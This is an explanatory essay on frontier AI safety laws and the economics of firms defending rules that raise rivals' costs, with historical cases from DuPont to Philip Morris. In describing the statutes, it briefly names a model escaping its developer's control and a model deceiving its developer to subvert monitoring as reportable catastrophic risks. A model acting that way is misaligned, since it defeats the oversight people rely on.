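# Frontier AI developers as defenders of safety rules that raise rivals' costs

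## What does it mean for a company to defend a rule that burdens its rivals?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require these companies to assess their models for severe risks, document how they manage those risks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor. The laws are new, and the American ones could be overridden. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of the regimes up to June 2026, describes the Trump administration's push for a light federal law that would replace the state laws.

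Companies subject to these rules might end up defending them. A company that has hired the staff, written the procedures and signed the contracts that a rule requires cannot get that money back if a legislature repeals the rule. Repeal would save it the yearly cost of complying, but would also spare competitors that have not yet paid the initial costs, including newcomers. If losing that advantage would outweigh the saving, the company is better off keeping the rule, and its lobbyists have a reason to protect a law they may once have fought. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for the general tactic of gaining an advantage by making competitors' costs rise more than one's own. A company need not be acting in bad faith to defend such a rule, because it can both believe in the rule and profit from it, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which motivated it.

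### What the rules require

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,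 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

New York and Illinois adopted these definitions almost word for word. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also charges large developers a share of the regulator's running costs and authorises the new office that enforces it to consider further reporting requirements, so the burden could grow without another vote in the legislature.

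Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its yearly independent audit as the requirement that goes beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor examines whether the company has met the act's framework and disclosure duties and how good its internal controls are. The act does not require anyone to re-run the tests on the model itself.

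The European regime has a wider reach because it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists that threshold as under review. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of such models to evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard has to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means.

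| Legislature and law | Who it covers | What they owe | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework and most other duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety framework, reviewed yearly; report with each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
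| New York State Senate: RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years; share of the regulator's costs; no whistleblower section | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois General Assembly: SB 315 | Same thresholds | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement and fee; yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
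| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations); lighter documentation and copyright duties for other general-purpose models | Notice to the Commission; model evaluation with adversarial testing; risk mitigation; incident reports without undue delay; cybersecurity | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

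The penalties differ by more than the table suggests. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large in the three states, and a negligible share for the biggest. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets a ceiling that rises with company size. The Commission's AI Office also has stronger tools than fines. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It has had these powers for only four months, since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For a large developer in the United States, then, the burden of the rules is mostly the work of complying.

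It is unclear how much of that work is new. The California and New York statutes both include a legislative finding that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. Such findings are meant to justify a bill, not to measure companies' costs. Still, this one fits the pattern CSIS found across nine regimes and proposals, that the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Rules based on existing practice cost little for the companies that already follow it,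 and are probably also the easiest for those companies to defend.

### What a company builds in order to comply

Compliance machinery is the staff, procedures, software and outside contracts that a company uses to meet such rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the usual parts: risk assessments, governance frameworks, incident reporting and public reports on new models, often called system cards or model cards. Illinois also requires outside verification.

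Risk evaluation is the part that developers repeat for every model. Staff first decide what level of capability would make a model dangerous, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. They test each new model against that threshold, choose safeguards and review whether those are sufficient before the company releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. European law also requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail.

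SB 53 lists ten subjects for a company's framework, from the use of outside assessors to the risk that a model will evade oversight while the company uses it internally. The company writes the framework, chooses its own thresholds and faces penalties if it breaks its commitments. It may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore keep defending the statute while loosening its own commitments under it, so anyone judging its support would have to read its framework as well as its lobbying record.

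To report incidents, developers need people who can recognise a reportable event quickly. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. One reportable category is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that doesn't watch its internal systems closely would be unlikely to notice this. Security requirements centre on the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need. Smaller requirements are to store unredacted documents for five years and, in California and Illinois, to run an anonymous channel for worried employees, with monthly updates to whoever used it and quarterly reports to directors.

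From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to give an outside auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read those versions on the developer's premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

A developer would continue some of this compliance work even if the rule were repealed. It would guard its model weights under any law because they are among its most valuable assets. But a quarterly summary for California's emergency services office probably has no other use, so the developer would likely stop writing it. Repeal would save the company only what it spends on work it would then stop doing.

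### Four kinds of support

Headlines about companies that "back regulation" run together four acts, and each is evidence of something different.

A company may support a rule before it passes by endorsing the bill, testifying for it or offering its own draft. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators while the states were debating theirs. By then a company has spent nothing to comply with the law, though it may have spent a good deal voluntarily. It may support the rule because it believes in it, wants one predictable standard, fears a harsher bill or expects the rule to burden its rivals. Early support is therefore weak evidence on whether money already spent on compliance leads a company to defend a rule.

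Once a rule is in force, a company may simply accept it by publishing the framework, filing the disclosure statement and paying the fee. The law requires all of this, so compliance reveals almost nothing about what the company would prefer. The same is largely true of signing Europe's Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties apply even to companies that don't sign.

The conjecture concerns companies that defend a rule against repeal. When someone proposes removing the duties, the company spends money or political capital to keep them by lobbying against the repeal bill, supporting the state in court or asking Congress to preserve the substance of the law. This is better evidence than the other acts because the company had a chance to be freed from the duties and argued against it.

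In the United States, the most likely form of repeal is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

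Preemption makes defence harder to recognise, because a company might ask Congress to replace the state laws with a national one that contains the same duties. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes something close to this, a federal framework that builds on the three state laws. Such a company would give up the state statutes but perhaps keep their obligations. The obligations are what matter for the conjecture, because a rival would have to pay to meet them. A company that asks Congress to preempt the state laws without replacing them is not defending the rules in any useful sense.

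The remaining act is resisting a stronger rule, such as a requirement for outside testing. A duty to retain a third-party evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed before the final text. CSIS reports that a similar duty in the first version of the RAISE Act met fierce opposition, and it was also dropped. Illinois then enacted its audit requirement. A company could, without contradiction, lobby to keep the reporting duties it already meets and against an audit it has never undergone, because the audit would cost it more money and it might have no head start on its rivals. If the company also defends the existing rule against repeal, it is protecting that rule at roughly its present strength.

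### Capture and durability

One standard for judging a company that defends a rule burdening its rivals is whether the rule amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed that outsiders test or certify frontier models, critics feared that rules meant to make AI safer would entrench the largest companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that the three companies already had the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Whether a rule amounts to capture depends on what it contains, how it came to contain it and whom it serves.

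The other standard is durability, meaning whether a rule survives changes of government, industry campaigns and fading public attention. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a law, once in force, changes who has a stake in it and so changes later politics. An audit requirement, for example, creates auditors who earn a living from it, and a reporting rule gives companies that have built a reporting system something to lose. A rule meets this standard if enough people with influence would oppose its removal, whatever the rule requires. The same lobbying campaign can be evidence on both standards.

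## When does a costly rule leave an established company better off?

A rule that costs a company money can still raise its profits if it costs competitors much more. Economists worked out most of the theory between 1971 and 1983, with industries such as trucking, oil and retailing in mind. The theory applies fairly easily to frontier AI, but whether an established company benefits depends heavily on which kind of cost a rule imposes and who escapes it.

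### What industries want from the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, laid the groundwork in 1971 with *The theory of economic regulation*, which argues that industries generally obtain the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can, and an industry might use that power to get cash subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. The American oil industry had obtained import quotas instead of cash, and Stigler's explanation is that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. Stigler's general hypothesis is that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

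Stigler's evidence is uneven. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better and where railway freight travelled long distances, since trucks competed with railways mainly on short hauls. These factors accounted for about half the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler ran a similar test on when states began to license occupations, but concedes that the results are not robust.

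Stigler also thought that politics limits what the largest companies can get. In his account, small firms have more influence with legislators than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Political procedures also cause expensive delays and let outsiders take part in decisions. On this reasoning, large AI developers should find it hard to obtain a rule that falls heavily on small ones, and the three state laws do exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most duties.

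The theory fits best where an industry asked for the rule. Safety rules are often adopted despite an industry's objections, and many of them do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post about the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler, describes a milder version that fits these cases better. In this version, a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large, established firms, even if the industry didn't write it, because those firms can handle its financial and administrative costs more easily.

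### How raising a rival's costs pays

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain how a company can profit by making its competitors' costs higher. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later, this strategy doesn't require an initial loss. A rival with higher costs soon cuts its output, which lets the other company raise its price or market share straight away, even if the rival never leaves the market. The tools they mention include supplier boycotts, exclusive contracts, advertising races and government regulation. They note that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

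Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small producers that take the market price as given. When the fringe's costs rise, it supplies less at any price and leaves more of the demand to the dominant firm. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost does. How far that price can rise depends on how readily buyers would give up the product. If they would all do so at the slightest increase, the dominant firm gains nothing from its rivals' higher costs.

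Salop and Scheffman imagine a firm that chooses to impose these costs. A company that defends an existing statute may have had no part in passing it, and may even have opposed it, but the costs affect its profits in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms, an incumbent and a rival, sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each has a unit cost of 10 and chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. That output is half of what remains after subtracting the firm's unit cost and the other firm's output from 100. When both firms choose this way, each produces 30 units and the price is 40. Each makes a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total.

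For any pair of unit costs at which both firms keep producing, the results are:

- price = (100 + incumbent's cost + rival's cost) / 3
- incumbent's output = (100 − 2 × incumbent's cost + rival's cost) / 3

The incumbent's margin on each unit happens to equal its output, so its profit is the square of that second figure.

| What the rule does | Price | Incumbent earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
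| No rule | 40.0 | 900 | 900 |
| Adds 2 to the incumbent's unit cost and 6 to the rival's | 42.7 | 940 | 711 |
| Adds 2 to both | 41.3 | 860 | 860 |
| Adds 2 to the incumbent's and exempts the rival | 40.7 | 822 | 940 |

When the rule adds 2 to the incumbent's cost and 6 to the rival's, the price rises by 2.7, which more than covers the incumbent's extra 2. The incumbent's profit rises by 40, while the rival's falls by 189. If the rule instead adds 2 to each company's cost, each company's profit falls by 40.

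Under the price formula, adding 1 to the incumbent's unit cost raises the price by only 1/3, so its margin falls by 2/3. Adding 1 to the rival's unit cost also raises the price by 1/3, which adds 1/3 to the incumbent's margin. The incumbent therefore gains only if the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. With the straight-line demand curve used here, this condition holds until the rival stops producing. A curved one would give a somewhat different multiple.

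Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, derives the same "more than twice" condition in a model of companies lobbying over climate policy, and extends it to larger markets. In a market of five firms that are all subject to the rule, a firm gains if its competitors' costs rise, on average, more than 1.25 times as much as its own. If two of its competitors are exempt, the other two's costs must rise, on average, more than 2.5 times as much as its own. The exempt firms always gain, because they sell at the higher price and the rule doesn't raise their costs.

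Kennard tested the idea using lobbying over a 2009 bill in Congress to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Companies were more likely to support the bill if more of their competitors were in areas with coal reserves, where carbon rules would probably hit hardest. Whether a company was itself in such an area made no detectable difference. The pattern held after Kennard accounted for free permits, though companies expecting to receive them were also more likely to support the bill. These findings are correlations, and they bear only on why companies support a rule before enactment. The bill never became law, so the study could not test whether companies would defend it afterwards.

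### Costs that do not grow with sales

Much of the cost of testing and reporting rules is fixed, unlike the cost in the table. Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor costs roughly the same whether a model has one million users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. In the example, a fixed yearly cost that both firms can afford changes neither firm's output, so the price stays the same and both firms earn less, even if the rival pays far more than the incumbent.

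A fixed cost helps the incumbent only when it is large enough to keep a competitor out. A newcomer that expects to earn 900 a year will stay away if complying would cost it more than 900. The incumbent then has the market to itself, produces 45, charges 55 and earns 2,025 before compliance costs, which is 1,125 more than it earned with a competitor. If complying costs each company 1,000 a year, the incumbent is still 125 better off with the rule than without it.

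Real cases are probably less clear-cut. Compliance costs might delay a competitor's product by some months, or use up staff and capital it needed elsewhere, and the incumbent would gain some fraction of the 1,125. But the incumbent gains nothing if an equally well-funded competitor pays those costs and carries on as before.

### Why a company might oppose a rule and later defend it

Let G be the incumbent's yearly gain from weaker competition, before compliance costs. Let K be the one-off cost of building its compliance systems, spread over the years the company expects to use them, and let r be the recurring cost of compliance.

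Before enactment, all of these costs lie ahead. The company favours the rule if

G > K + r.

Once it has built the machinery, only G and r are still at stake, so it favours keeping the rule if

G > r.

A company whose G falls between r and K + r will oppose the rule before it is enacted and defend it afterward, even if its estimate of G stays the same. In the example, G is 1,125. If the machinery costs 4,000 to build, or 800 a year over five years, and 500 a year to run, enactment would cost the incumbent 1,300 a year for a gain of 1,125, so it lobbies against the bill. If someone proposes repeal two years later, the machinery is already built, so repeal would save the incumbent only 500 a year and let in a competitor that would cost it 1,125. It therefore lobbies to keep the law.

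The money already spent is not in itself a reason to defend the rule, because repeal would not bring it back. In this example, a company with a G of 400 should welcome repeal however much it has spent on compliance. K matters because the incumbent no longer has to pay it, but a newcomer must pay it to enter. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris model a related process, in which people who benefit from a policy take actions that make them willing to pay more to keep it. They show that a policy can persist in this way even when an alternative would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

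How much K matters to a company at the start depends partly on its owners. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, found that American firms with more short-term investors oppose climate policy more, which they attribute to pressure against paying costs now for gains later. Spreading K over two years instead of five raises the yearly figure from 800 to 2,000 but leaves r unchanged. A company with impatient owners should therefore fight harder against enactment, but it has no extra reason to want repeal once the money is spent.

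A company that built most of its compliance systems before any law required them has already spent most of its K when the bill comes up, so it should support enactment on almost the same terms as retention. *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (Kovvali, 2023) argues more generally that companies that reform themselves may stop resisting outside regulation or even come to support it. If the California and New York legislatures were right that the major AI developers had already published safety frameworks, some of those developers may have faced only a small K.

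### When the company would rather see the rule go

The argument for keeping the rule fails if the recurring cost, r, is large. If r were 1,200 a year, the incumbent in the example would rather save that money than keep its 1,125 gain. Testing every new model and yearly audits are both recurring costs, so having complied may give companies the least reason to defend the most demanding duties. However, r does not include tests that a developer would run anyway.

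It also stops holding once competitors have complied. If the rival has built its own machinery and both firms pay 500 a year to run it, repeal would save each of them that money without changing how they compete. Both would want the rule gone, unless it was still keeping out a third company. G may therefore be high in the first years of a law, while the incumbent is ahead, and shrink as others catch up.

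Exemptions have a similar effect. A rival that the rule doesn't cover can enter or expand without complying, while the incumbent pays to comply and gets nothing in return. The incumbent then has reason to want the rule either repealed or extended to the rival. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) describes the push for extension among companies facing foreign competition, which try to get their home country's rules adopted in their rivals' countries.

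A company that prefers to keep a rule may still not lobby for it. Lobbying costs money and every other incumbent shares the benefit, so each has an incentive to leave the work to the others. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into such campaigns, which would apply to frontier AI. Political conditions also matter. *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling 2015) sorts companies by whether a rule helps or hurts them and by how much pressure for regulation they perceive. In the version that Vormedal and Meckling later developed, a company that a rule hurts opposes it when the political climate is hostile to regulation and offers tactical support when the climate is favourable. A company that the rule helps supports it in a favourable climate but may stay silent in a hostile one, where lobbying is costly and unlikely to succeed.

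That last possibility is a problem for the retention argument, since repeal bills tend to appear when the mood has turned against regulation. *Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions in climate politics, finds that the dynamics within a coalition can also lead a firm to adopt "strategic opposition" to a policy. A frontier developer's silence during a repeal fight would therefore be weak evidence that it wanted the rule repealed.

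### Bootleggers, Baptists and other supporters

After joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations to remove needless costs. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always object to the costly rules, and a few feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of them.

Yandle's explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), is a parable about laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them too, because they face no legal competition that day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers profit. Yandle later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It is crude for present purposes mainly because an observer can tell a Baptist from a bootlegger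 by what each does for a living, whereas a frontier developer that warns of catastrophic risks and also sells the models could be either, or both.

The 1983 article also considers why a company might turn against a rule that protects it. New technology can make the protected business less attractive than one the rules bar the company from entering, as happened to AT&T when microwave and satellite links surpassed its wires. Unexpected changes in the price of labour, materials or capital can have the same effect, because companies seek rules that suit the costs they expect. In the terms used above, the company stops defending the rule because G falls or r rises.

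Raising rivals' costs is only one self-interested reason to support a safety rule. If legislators seem bound to act, a company may also back a mild bill to head off a severe one. *Hedging and Government Mandated Changes* (2021) traces the word "hedging" to finance, where it means placing contradictory bets at the same time. A company that hedges might endorse a bill in public while its trade association works against it.

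Companies that operate in many places also save money if every legislature applies the same standard. The content of the rule may matter less to them than its uniformity. According to Vormedal and Meckling, federal climate legislation appealed to some large American emitters partly because they feared different systems in different states.

Legal protection is another possible motive. If a model contributes to a disaster, its developer will want to show a court that it took reasonable care. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of such care, though usually not as a complete defence. Without a statute, the developer would have to argue about what a careful company does, with no agreed standard. The value of this protection grows with the damages a company might face and doesn't depend on competitors' costs.

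A rule can also make a company's promises more believable. Customers such as banks and hospitals can't easily check whether a developer tests its models properly. They may trust a published safety framework more if the developer faces a fine for breaking it. A careful company gains from this even when its competitors can comply cheaply, although it gains most if they can't meet the standard.

A serious incident at one developer could frighten customers away from the others too, or prompt a legislature to pass emergency restrictions on the whole industry. A developer that is already careful therefore has an interest in making the others careful.

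Finally, the people who run a company may believe that the rule makes a catastrophe less likely. That belief may have led the company to build its compliance systems early, which would also give it a commercial interest in the rule.

### Telling the motives apart

A company with any of these motives could issue the same press release, but companies with different motives behave differently when someone offers them a substitute for the rule or when circumstances change.

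| Main motive | What the company would accept instead | What would end its support |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Another rule that burdens rivals as much | Rivals comply cheaply or win an exemption |
| Forestalling a worse rule | No rule at all, if the threat has passed | The harsher bill loses its backers |
| One standard | A uniform national rule, even a much weaker one | Other legislatures adopt conflicting versions anyway |
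| Legal cover | A liability shield with few duties attached | Courts give compliance little weight |
| Customer trust | A private certificate that buyers believe in | Buyers stop caring, or distrust the official standard |
| A competitor's accident | Anything that makes competitors equally careful | Evidence that competitors comply on paper only |
| Belief in the rule | A different measure that reduces the risk as much | Evidence that the rule does not reduce the risk |

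The most useful test may be how a company reacts to proposals that would lower its competitors' compliance costs, such as free testing tools or a government laboratory that evaluates models at public expense. A company that believes in the rule or worries about a competitor's accident should welcome them. A company that profits from those costs should resist them, or at least not offer its own tools. But Kennard proves that, under some conditions, lowering the weaker competitor's compliance costs leads to less regulation overall, because the stronger company then has less reason to lobby for it.

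Vormedal and Meckling apply two tests to companies in American climate politics. They use a company's assets to work out whether a policy would raise its profits, then compare the answer with the company's position. They also check whether the company takes the same position everywhere, including through its trade associations. By these tests, several oil companies and coal-burning utilities that backed the 2009 carbon bill did so tactically. They stood to lose from carbon limits, made their support depend on generous free permits, and stayed in associations that were working against the bill. Vormedal and Meckling expect tactical support to disappear quickly when the political mood changes, and support that matches a company's interests to last longer.

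They call the second kind "sincere", meaning only that it matches the company's commercial interests. Their tests can't distinguish a company that defends a profitable rule out of conviction from one that defends it for the money. An observer would need a case in which the two motives would lead the company to act differently. One would be a company defending a rule that costs it more than it costs competitors and brings it no offsetting advantage with courts or customers. Another would be a company that keeps paying for outside tests after the rule is repealed, when no law or customer requires them.

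## Have established companies backed safety rules to burden their rivals?

Established companies in industries from cotton spinning to toys have backed safety rules that hurt their competitors, and some of those rules greatly benefited the public. It is harder to show that the companies backed the rules because they would hurt competitors. Philip Morris had to release its internal documents and DuPont's officials talked to researchers, but for most other companies scholars can only infer a motive from who gained.

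### Mills and slaughterhouses

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and set up a small national inspectorate. Reformers had campaigned for such a law by publicising what mill work did to children. *Factory Regulation* (Marvel, 1977) argues that the owners of large steam-powered mills also had a commercial reason to want it. Smaller rural mills ran on water wheels, relied more on children and made up for dry spells by working very long days when the river was high. Steam mills could keep regular hours all year, so the Act cost them less.

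In the blog post *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), Jane Takes on History finds the argument credible but doubts that Marvel proves it. Moos (2017), in *The Political Economy of State Regulation*, argues instead that the state was settling conflicts within and between capital and labour that the market could not settle. For instance, a mill owner willing to shorten hours could hardly do so while competitors ran longer ones. The benefit to children is also uncertain, because Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of the cotton mill workforce had already fallen significantly before any effective law, as experienced adult workers became available.

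Small local slaughterhouses sought protection from larger rivals through American meat inspection. During the 1880s, the big Chicago packers began shipping refrigerated beef more cheaply than local slaughterhouses could produce it. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) traces the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 partly to those slaughterhouses and to farmers who sold cattle to the packers. The *Meat packing* page on Mises Wiki, a libertarian site, quotes Libecap as finding no evidence of a major health problem from beef at the time. If that is right, inspection did little for public health, though it did help exporters answer European bans on American pork.

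Congress considered a federal meat inspection bill in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with conditions in the large packers' plants. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the large packers wanted federal inspection because it would reassure foreign buyers and cover smaller competitors that had escaped it. They still fought an early version of the bill that would have charged packers for the inspections, and persuaded Congress to pay for them out of the federal budget.

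### Selling the replacement

DuPont's case is unusual because the company supported limits on its own product. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and DuPont resisted regulation for the next decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

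CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers had turned against them in aerosols, which left manufacturers with too much capacity, and prices after inflation stayed flat for more than ten years. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s but expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. No customer would pay that while CFCs were available, but a worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. Buyers could afford the higher price because the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, which required sophisticated chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. Small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers.

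British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were soon claiming that only an immediate 85% cut in production of chlorofluorocarbons would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began their own review and concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them also believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont endorsed international limits that September. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it preferred the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required a 50% cut, to a faster phase-out in the United States. Its support also depended on assurances that the treaty would not favour European producers.

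DuPont's chairman said the company had simply acted on the evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit, but they argue mainly from the economics of the business, and the dates fit either account. A DuPont manager spoke more openly about profit in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, saying that chemical companies earn their profits when a product is new and again when it is being phased out.

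DuPont helped start the regulation of CFCs, which has allowed the ozone layer to recover, but it could not control the process and gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and placed limits on one family of substitutes, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Electronics manufacturers, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning.

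Dow Chemical had a similar experience with a solvent. The Clean Air Act of 1970 raised the solvent's sales because customers used it to replace chemicals that the law restricted, according to a teaching case from the EPA (2017). When the Montreal Protocol later targeted the solvent, Dow defended it before Congress and the press.

In *For Safety or Profit?* (2020), Rebecca Perlman reports that makers of farm chemicals sometimes favour stricter rules for their own ageing products, particularly once patents expire and generic manufacturers can copy them. A company with a patented replacement loses little when a regulator restricts the old chemical, but a generic manufacturer may have no replacement to sell. The original company also holds much of the safety data, which it can disclose to push the regulator towards a stricter limit.

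### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

When the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. By then Philip Morris, the largest in the United States, was preparing to ask for regulation. Landman, writing for the advocacy site PR Watch, describes a 1998 memo in which Philip Morris lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting a new regulatory regime. Berlind wanted to preserve the principle that adults may choose to take the risk of smoking. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* cites a 1999 company presentation that described working with regulators on open scientific questions as desirable.

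McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco*, studied internal documents released under the tobacco industry's 1998 legal settlement with the states. They concluded that Philip Morris sought regulation to repair a public image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. It also hoped to look like a legitimate maker of a risky product and to improve its position in court. The company's market research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005). McDaniel and Malone do not emphasise burdening competitors as one of the company's aims.

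In 2004, Philip Morris and major health groups supported the same tobacco bills (Givel 2005). Philip Morris's competitors Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the legislation because they thought its restrictions on advertising and new products would make it harder to take customers from Marlboro, the leading brand. Critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" for the same reason. Congress passed a version in June 2009. One provision fell most heavily on Philip Morris, because the Act funds the FDA's tobacco work through fees based on market share, and Philip Morris had the largest share.

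The Act gave Philip Morris a regulator with real powers and some firm limits on their use. It banned most cigarette flavours other than menthol, outlawed labels such as "light" and gave the FDA power over ingredients, but it forbade the agency to ban cigarettes outright or require zero nicotine. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), a critique of the Act, objects that it overrides state product standards and makes the FDA consider whether a rule is technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. These conditions give the industry grounds to sue over any regulation it dislikes.

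### Toy testing after the 2007 recalls

In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys because of lead paint or loose magnets. That September the toy industry's trade association, which included Mattel, asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 tightened the limits on lead and required manufacturers to have children's products tested by accredited outside laboratories.

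The Act made an exception for a manufacturer's own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that management could not influence the results. Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, had such laboratories and obtained approval for them in 2009, which gave it one of the cheapest ways to comply. A workshop making a few dozen wooden toys had to pay an outside laboratory and had few sales over which to spread the bill.

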